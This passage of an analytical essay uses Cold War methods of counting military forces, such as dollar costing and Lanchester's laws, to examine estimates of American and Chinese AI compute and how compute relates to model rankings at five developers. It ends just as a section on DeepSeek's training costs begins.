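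The scores were still more informative than a count of divisions. A Warsaw Pact division and a NATO division could differ greatly in size and equipment, and the scores at least made analysts state how much they thought each difference mattered.

### Adding up forces in dollars

Analysts can also weight forces by cost. The CIA estimated what the Soviet armed forces would cost at American prices and wages, so it could compare the total with American defence spending.

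The economist Franklyn Holzman objected in 1980, in *Are the Soviets Really Outspending the U.S. on Defense?*, that pricing Soviet forces in dollars made the Soviet effort look too large. The Soviet Union used many conscripts because it paid them very little, so pricing them at American wages inflated the total. The United States paid its soldiers well and relied more on advanced equipment. Because that equipment was expensive to make in the Soviet Union, pricing American forces in roubles would make the American effort look too large. Economists call this an index-number problem, in which each country looks larger when measured in the other's prices.

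A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Country A has 2 million soldiers and buys 3,000 aircraft in a year, while country B has 4 million soldiers and buys 2,000 aircraft. The prices are imaginary:

| | Soldier's yearly cost | Cost of one aircraft | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's prices | 20,000 dollars | 10 million dollars | 70 billion dollars | 100 billion dollars |
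| B's prices | 2,000 roubles | 10 million roubles | 34 billion roubles | 28 billion roubles |

B spends 43 per cent more than A when both are measured in A's prices, but A spends 21 per cent more than B when both are measured in B's prices. If A doubles its soldiers' pay, B's estimated spending in A's prices rises by 80 billion dollars, although nothing in B has changed.

Neither price list is correct, so a careful comparison would show both. Costing was more useful for judging how heavily defence weighed on the Soviet economy, though it did not show which army would win. A CIA article reports that similar methods produced a much lower estimate of Soviet gold reserves in 1962 than experts had accepted on intuition. The lower estimate helped reveal how hard it was for the Soviet government to pay for both arms and civilian goods.

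### Lanchester's laws

Force scores also multiply the number of weapons by their quality, so 500 weapons with a quality of 2 count the same as 1,000 weapons with a quality of 1. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester had shown during the First World War that this equivalence holds in some kinds of battle and fails badly in others.

Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on two sides that are still fighting. In a battle of aimed fire, every unit can see and shoot at any enemy. Each *A* unit destroys *a* enemies per minute, and each *B* unit destroys *b*. The losses are then:

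d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Adding up the losses from the starting numbers, *A*₀ and *B*₀, gives:

*a*(*A*₀² − *A*²) = *b*(*B*₀² − *B*²)

Under Lanchester's square law, the sides are evenly matched when *aA*₀² = *bB*₀², so strength rises in proportion to quality but with the square of numbers.

If 500 units face 1,000, an even battle requires *a* × 250,000 = *b* × 1,000,000, so each unit on the smaller side must be four times as effective. Suppose each of the 1,000 destroys 0.01 enemies per minute. Together they destroy ten per minute, or 2 per cent of the smaller force. To destroy 2 per cent of the larger force, the 500 must destroy 20 per minute, or 0.04 each. If the smaller side's units were only twice as effective, the larger side would win with about 707 units left.

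Numbers count twice in this law because the larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more units. A commander can exploit this by fighting parts of the enemy's force separately. If a force of 1,000 units fights two groups of 500 equally good units, one after the other, it destroys both and has about 707 units left. If the two groups had fought together, the battle would have been even.

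The linear law describes other battles. Suppose both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets. A larger force still fires more shots, but it also presents more targets for the enemy's shots to hit. Each side's losses then depend on both numbers:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

Here *a* and *b* measure how effective each unit's fire is against each enemy unit in the area. Dividing the equations gives d*A*/d*B* = *b*/*a*, and therefore:

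*a*(*A*₀ − *A*) = *b*(*B*₀ − *B*)

An even battle now requires *aA*₀ = *bB*₀, so the 500 units need to be only twice as effective as the 1,000. The same law applies to a series of duels in which only one unit from each side can fight at a time.

Both laws assume that all units on one side are identical, that their effectiveness stays constant, that neither side receives reinforcements, and that nobody retreats or runs out of ammunition. The square law also assumes that survivors switch immediately to new targets, and the linear law for area fire assumes that units remain equally spread out over a fixed area. Real battles break most of these conditions. A tank force may use aimed fire in open country and lose sight of its targets in a forest, so the advantage it gains from numbers can change within a day.

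The laws are therefore more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a force score than for predicting a winner. Treating double quality as a substitute for double numbers assumes the linear law, even if unintentionally. Comparing many copies of a weaker AI model with fewer copies of a stronger one also requires an assumption about how much quality makes up for smaller numbers, though copies working on separate tasks don't fit either law.

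### What numbers and technology leave out

Marshall thought that most comparisons of forces avoided the real question, which was how well one country's forces could deal with another's in particular wars. Lists of men and weapons were only inputs to an estimate of military power. Distance and supply could change the answer completely. Studies of transport in Asia, for instance, found that the United States could support forces surprisingly far into the continent compared with China, even near India's northern border.

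Analysts might not have been able to rank countries consistently by military power. Even if country A can defeat B and B can defeat C, A may be unable to defeat C, because each pair may fight in a different place and with different weapons. Analysts also could not simply add together the forces of an alliance, because those forces differed in training and the members might not share the same aims.

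Marshall also criticised the assumption that matching forces are equal. Governments responded to enemy bombers with more bombers, when air defences might have been more useful. Arms negotiators made the same assumption. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attacks, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and bombers, while the Soviet side wanted to monitor ground troops. The West did not offer to let each side monitor what it feared most, which Marshall attributed to a strong belief that both sides should accept the same arrangement.

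Marshall's best evidence against simple counts was the German attack of 1940, which quickly defeated French and British forces of similar size and equipment. The available calculations assumed that both sides would use their forces equally well. Judging from history, he thought this was one of the less likely cases.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle tested this point in *Military Power* (2004), using statistics on wars since 1900, three case studies and computer simulations. He found that the side with more soldiers won only about half the time, and that measures of technological superiority predicted the winner little better. He argued that the missing factor was force employment, or how an army uses its troops and weapons. Since the First World War, successful attackers have dispersed, used cover, and combined movement with fire that keeps defenders' heads down. Successful defenders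 have spread their positions over a great depth and kept reserves behind them.

In two of Biddle's cases, the outcome was the opposite of what numbers and technology would predict. In March 1918 a German offensive broke through British lines in France with few tanks and without the large numerical advantage of earlier attacks that had failed. Much of the British defence was too thin and too far forward. In July 1944 British armoured divisions attacked near Caen, in Normandy, with far more tanks than the Germans and control of the air, but a deep German defence stopped them within days.

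The third case, the 1991 Gulf War, shows that technology still matters, because better American weapons made Iraqi mistakes much more damaging. American tank crews had heat-detecting sights that let them see through darkness and blowing sand. Iraqi units had dug their tanks in badly and failed to post adequate lookouts. When Biddle's simulations removed either the American technological advantage or the Iraqi mistakes, American losses rose sharply.

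Three cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and Biddle chose them because they were difficult for rival theories. The statistics cover many more wars but use cruder measures. His argument is also hard to apply before a war, because forecasters can count an army's tanks from satellite images but must judge how well the crews will use them from exercises, doctrine and past battles.

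## The American and Chinese chip counts

AI chips sit inside buildings, where satellites can't photograph them, so analysts estimate a country's compute by combining records of chip sales with what they can see of its data centres from outside. American compute is easier to measure, because Nvidia and the big cloud companies publish detailed accounts. China's total includes chips from Huawei, which reveals much less about its sales, as well as smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

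### How analysts count chips

Chip counts usually start from sales records. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending, according to its *Methodology* (2026) on chip ownership. It has no comparable revenue figures for Huawei, and in its sales data it calls its ranges for Huawei's chips "relatively unprincipled".

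Satellite images help show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres tells analysts to look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The chips turn electricity into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied about 210 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

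The analysts then estimate how many chips that power could run. A chip rated at 1,000 watts needs about 1,740 watts including its share of the servers and networking, so 100 megawatts can run about 57,000 of them. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying three months earlier. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, about twice as many as Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

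Epoch thinks 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has made larger errors while producing them. Its analysts once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious external cooling fans to base an estimate on. In December 2026 Epoch's list of sites covered only about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, so adding up the sites does not give a national total.

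### Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), for example, uses satellite images to date the opening of each building on Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Smears of colour in the imagery showed that Building 1's cooling fans were turning by June 2025, which meant the building was running. Two more buildings had opened by August 2026.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the cooling on four buildings, including one that had not yet opened, could support 286 megawatts. Only about 76 per cent of the racks in the surrounding district reportedly hold equipment, so Epoch reduced its estimate to 216 megawatts, including 170 for the three open buildings. Epoch inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the open buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

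The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 7 per cent as much compute. The estimate for Colossus 2 is more reliable than the one for Horinger, because SpaceX disclosed chip counts in an investor filing and the cooling equipment is consistent with them.

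If the power estimate for Horinger is wrong by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site has between 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 to 10 per cent of Colossus 2's total. If its racks are all full, it has about 107,000. Epoch also checked the substation, which can supply 304 megawatts, and the backup generators, which can supply 230 megawatts. Both figures fit the estimate, but they would also fit a much higher one.

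Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's compute but uses 18 per cent as much power, because its chips do only about 40 per cent as much arithmetic per watt. China also has a larger site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another campus in Inner Mongolia, which it says ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses. Even a perfect comparison of the biggest sites would reveal little about the two countries' totals, since one country may spread its chips over more sites.

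### What each ratio divides

National compute ratios differ mainly because they compare different quantities. Two estimates use the stock of chips at about the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese developers could use 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide, which leaves the rest of the world with six times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by owner, puts five American companies' share of the world's AI compute at over 70 per cent and Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

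Other ratios compare a year's production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China, though "makes" is used loosely, since the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives figures for the capital spending of the large cloud companies and for private investment in AI.

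| What the ratio divides | Period | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available to the rest of the world, by chips that Chinese developers can use | End of 2025 | 6 |
| Capital spending of large cloud companies, $764 billion by $102 billion | 2026 | 7.5 |
| Chips that five American companies own, by chips that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | 14 |
| Training compute | 2026 | 16 |
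| Private investment in AI, $285.9 billion by $12.4 billion | 2025 | 23 |
| Nvidia's production, by Huawei's | 2026 | 26 |
| All American production, by all Chinese production | 2026 | 50 |

The sixteen-fold figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report on the institute's study, describes it as a ratio of training compute, though people often quote it as the ratio of all AI compute. The study's other numbers support the training-compute reading. The institute credits China with 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and sixteen times that is 74 million. The whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025 and will have only 66 million by the end of 2026 if the stock grows 3.3-fold, its average yearly growth since 2022.

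Production ratios are much higher than stock ratios because much of China's stock consists of American chips. The stock Chinese developers can use is the better measure of what they can do now, while production is a better guide to what they could do if the United States managed to cut them off from American chips. The private investment ratio is the least informative about chips, because it leaves out Chinese government funds and includes much besides hardware.

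### Owned, smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk's estimate shows how much the Chinese total depends on which chips count as Chinese:

| How Chinese developers got the chips | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Bought from Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
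| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Chinese companies designed only about a third of this compute. In a separate estimate based on demand, ChinaTalk calculated that Chinese AI services needed 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, then divided by 55 per cent to allow for idle time, which gave 431,000 for inference. After adding training and other needs, it also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk says it would be surprised if the number were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

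Smuggling is hard to estimate because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and press reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legal channels by the end of 2025. It assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, though the true share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. As a check, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A single case can change such estimates substantially. When prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

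The rented chips are the most uncertain part of the count. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in other countries. According to 80,000 Hours, Tencent has a deal to rent chips from Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. Beijing encourages this arrangement and, according to Tom's Hardware, has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

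Counting by location assigns these chips to Malaysia or Norway, counting by ownership usually assigns them to an American or local cloud company, and counting by use assigns them to China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, concludes that China could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Replacing ChinaTalk's number with the lower figure gives the rest of the world seven times as much compute as China, while the higher figure gives China more than half of the world's compute. The latter result is hard to believe, but public records do not rule it out.

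It seems that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted this because of delays in sending data over long distances. During training the chips mostly communicate with each other, and the developer only has to bring in the data and take away the finished weights. In 2025 four Chinese engineers did roughly this when they flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The Institute for Progress expects rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It expects American-designed chips to make up about 65 per cent of all the compute available to China by then.

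### Memory and Huawei's output

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. With slower memory, the processor sits idle more of the time. The United States has banned the sale of HBM to China since December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make it in quantity.

Processors are less of a problem than memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, could make millions of Ascend processor dies a month with at most 20,000 silicon wafers, less than half of its advanced capacity at the end of 2025. The dies cannot become finished AI chips without memory.

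Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 750,000 will use slower memory, and another 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Only the remaining 240,000, or 16 per cent, will use Chinese HBM. The stockpile will probably run out during 2026. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company lacks "enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

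If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave it about 100 times ahead. Even if Chinese memory makers expanded very quickly, Huawei would therefore remain far behind, because its processors would become the main weakness.

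The ratio is smaller for memory bandwidth (how fast the chips can move data to and from memory), which often matters more for inference. By that measure, Nvidia's output is 71 times Huawei's in 2026 and 32 times in 2028, again assuming Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

Forecasts of Huawei's output have been badly wrong, but not by enough to bring Huawei close to Nvidia. In December 2025, McGuire assumed in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei would make 400,000 chips that year, and tested 800,000 as a deliberately high case. Epoch later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000. Even that many chips would provide only about 5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia's output. A similar error in the missile-gap forecasts could have changed which country seemed to be ahead.

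### Official Chinese totals

According to a speech on a Chinese government website, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, China had 1,590,000 PFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second, but the quoted total does not specify the kind of operation, which matters because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100, for example, can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion with 16-bit ones.

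If the official total counts 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000 H100s. If it counts 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Manufacturers also often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations, which doubles the figure. If the official total uses these doubled 8-bit speeds, it equals only 400,000 H100s. Until the government says which operations it counts, no one can use the total to settle arguments about the American lead.

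### Whether compute is the best single measure

McGuire calls the total computing power of a country's chips the "best single metric" of its ability to produce AI hardware. He also argues that America's lead in AI depends on compute alone, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity.

Compute deserves this much weight partly because it is scarce. Amazon expects to run short in 2026 and 2027, and Huawei cannot meet demand in its home market. Compute is also physical, so a large stock of chips needs buildings and cooling that outsiders can see. Developers need compute for experiments, training and serving users, and it does not spread between them as much of their knowledge does, through papers and departing employees.

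But a large advantage in compute has not produced an equally large advantage in models. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that a group of advanced democracies, which they call the G7+, is dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. The Institute for Progress still finds an American lead of 6.5 months, but estimates that a sixteen-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. It attributes much of the difference to distillation.

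Counting in H100-equivalents also leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek abandoned an attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) report that DeepSeek's tests found the Ascend 910C about 60 per cent as fast as an H100, although its specifications suggest 76 per cent. At the tested speed, Horinger's 105,000 910Cs would be equivalent to about 63,000 H100s. Blablová and Rahman also point out that dozens of Chinese developers share the country's chips, so no one company can put a large part of the national total into a single model.

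Counting in H100-equivalents can also understate China's capacity. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes a site with H20s that uses almost the same amount of power as Horinger but has only 32,000 H100-equivalents, which implies roughly 210,000 chips. If each chip can serve as many users as an H100, the standard count understates the site's capacity for running models by a factor of more than six.

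Compute is therefore a good measure of how much AI work a country could do, if the analyst chooses a unit that suits the work, but it is a poor guide to how good the country's best model is.

Some people compare electricity capacity instead of chips. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) reports that the United States has 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, only 2.3 times China's 24, and that China has another 50 gigawatts under construction or announced. Power is cheap in Inner Mongolia, and a data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build in China, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* argues that energy will decide the contest, but his figures support Qian's point that electricity is little use without advanced chips. He estimates that all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 could use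 no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

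## Compute and model quality at five American developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI developer, formerly xAI) all work under the same American rules, and each can buy or rent the best chips it can afford. Comparing them isolates the effect of compute better than comparing the United States with China, because export controls also change which chips Chinese developers can get and where they can use them. If compute largely determined quality, the companies with the most compute should have the best models.

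### How much compute each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
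| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity in a leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at its AI lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly two data centres in Memphis |

The OpenAI figure is among the better supported. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and Epoch AI calculated how many chips that could power, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also describes a second method, which divides OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices and gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives about a third more compute than the power method.

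Epoch's estimate for Anthropic relied on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, but the two companies may also account for their spending differently. Two Amazon sites that seem to serve Anthropic together had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

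Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what OpenAI used, but DeepMind used only part of that. Epoch estimates that 69 per cent of Google's chips were installed and running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business. Epoch guessed that DeepMind's models took 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent overall. The true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, so the estimate of DeepMind's compute has a wide range. Meta's total has to be divided in a similar way, because the company uses roughly half of its AI compute to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

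### Scores from one version of one index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted capability index and revises it often. It gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on 1 September 2026, but 53 on version 4.3 of the index, which had a harder coding test and a new test of office automation. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 on version 5. A reader who compared that score with the 66 and ignored the versions would conclude that Anthropic's models had got slightly worse.

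Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October, averages nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is first with 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 62, five points above its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

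Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. A stronger variant, Muse Wonder Full, had the best result of any model on one of the nine tests, answering questions about long PDF documents. But when version 5 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and the next model scored 50, so neither Muse Wonder Full nor any of SpaceXAI's Grok models could have scored more than 50 overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Many developers share China's smaller stock of chips, so Moonshot probably matched or beat Muse Wonder with less compute than Meta used.

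Meta and SpaceXAI are hard to rank against each other. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists Muse Wonder at 1659 points and Grok 4.7 at 1638 on a set of simulated office projects, one component of the index. This suggests that Meta was slightly ahead, but the component counts for only 15 per cent of the total.

### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With *n* companies, and *d* as the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is:

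*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

| Developer | Compute rank, December 2025 | Model rank, November 2026 | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so *ρ* is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. That looks like a fairly strong relationship, but five companies can finish in only 120 different orders, and 14 of those agree with the compute ranking at least this well. A model ranking drawn at random would therefore do as well about 12 per cent of the time. Small and quite plausible changes also move the result a long way:

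| Change | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Grok ranks above Muse Wonder | 0.6 |
| Anthropic had more compute than DeepMind | 0.9 |
| Anthropic had less compute than Meta | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's best model ranks above Anthropic's | 0.9 |
| Ranking by chips owned, not chips used | −0.6 |
| Model ranking from early September 2026 | 0.2 |

Both changes to Anthropic's compute rank are within Epoch's ranges. Other tests support putting OpenAI first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2 on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's previous model two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ranking developers by the chips they own gives a negative correlation with model quality because OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two best models, own hardly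 any of the chips they use.

The ranking can change quickly. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis placed Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Google ranked below these four and two Chinese companies, then released four models in seven weeks and rose to third. In August, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 had scored 61, level with OpenAI's best model at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). SpaceXAI had ended 2025 with about a third of OpenAI's compute.

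Scores also depend on how much inference compute the testers let a model use. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it scores 62, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra.

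The comparison shows that, among companies with this much compute, a 50 per cent lead does not reliably produce a better model. A weak correlation among these five would not prove that compute matters little in general, because OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI and all five had enough for very large training runs. Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The finding may not apply to a developer with a hundredth as much compute.

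### How compute changed during 2026

The compute figures are about 11 months older than the model scores. Some delay is reasonable, since developers spend months on research before they release a model, but the best models of November 2026 also used compute that came online during the year. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded especially fast:

| Compute spending | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
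| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion planned for the year | about $3 billion in the first quarter, $6 billion in the second |

Anthropic spent nearly as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year.

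Some of Anthropic's new compute came from a competitor, SpaceXAI, which agreed to rent it all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The December figures count Colossus 1 as SpaceXAI's, and it was equivalent to about half of the compute SpaceXAI was using at the time. SpaceX has also rented capacity to Google while enlarging Colossus 2, so it is unclear how much compute it now has available.

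If the forecasts are right, Anthropic and OpenAI now have about the same amount of compute. Assuming Meta and SpaceXAI still rank fourth and fifth, the correlation between compute and the November model ranking is 0.97 if Google has less compute than Anthropic and OpenAI, and 0.67 if it has more. Compute and model quality may therefore be much more closely related than the old compute figures suggest, but nobody can tell without a better estimate of Google's compute.

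Even a correlation of 0.97 would not show whether compute causes model quality or the reverse, because compute helps a company build a good model and a good model brings in money for more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that growth helped it pay for more chips.

### How developers divide their compute

Only final training runs directly produce the models that Artificial Analysis tests. The rest of a developer's compute goes to serving customers and to the experiments that determine how good those runs are.

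According to Epoch, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development, including all training, and the other half for inference for around a billion users. Epoch based this split on reported spending, of which research and development made up about $8 billion out of $16.3 billion. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. For 2024, Epoch had estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. It found the same pattern at other developers. If that was still true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

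Anthropic devoted more than half of its 2025 compute spending to research and training, but the exact share is unknown. If it was 73 per cent, Anthropic had as much research compute as OpenAI, even though OpenAI's total compute was 46 per cent larger. A company with fewer users to serve can therefore keep up in research with considerably less total compute.

The two totals also differ in how they count cloud sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the compute involved, so Epoch includes it in Anthropic's total. Epoch estimated this compute from a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of the revenue. Their share was probably 20 to 40 per cent, which implies sales of roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's inference revenue. Since inference took less than half of Anthropic's compute,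 the cloud sales used about 10 per cent of the total. Microsoft ran a similar service with OpenAI's models but paid for the chips itself, and OpenAI's total probably leaves them out. Including them could raise that total by up to a quarter, though OpenAI could not have moved those chips to research.

The best clue to DeepMind's compute is a line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that consists mainly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, close to OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development expenses. Both figures include salaries and other costs, but Google designs many of its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, so it gets more compute per dollar. Epoch concludes that DeepMind probably used about a million H100-equivalents for research and may well have had more research compute than OpenAI. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at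 about 40 per cent of all Google's compute, which would be roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents on Epoch's count of working chips. Epoch estimates that DeepMind had 1.58 million in total, which would leave very little for running Gemini, so either the SemiAnalysis share is too high or Epoch's total is too low.

On either estimate, a shortage of research compute is unlikely to explain Google's low position in September. Meta's results are harder to interpret. Meta said it would train its frontier models on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it built in late 2024 and which held about 15 per cent of its AI compute at the time. It began hiring heavily for its new AI laboratory only in 2025, so its compute may have grown faster than its researchers' ability to use it well.

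## DeepSeek's cheap training runs and the measurement of algorithmic efficiency

The Chinese company DeepSeek had less compute than the largest American developers, but in December 2024 it released V3, a model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. It reported a training cost of about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason at length before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's shares then fell by about 17 per cent. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) links the fall in technology shares to DeepSeek's low costs and prices, which challenged assumptions about how much compute a leading model requires.

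### What the $5.6 million covered

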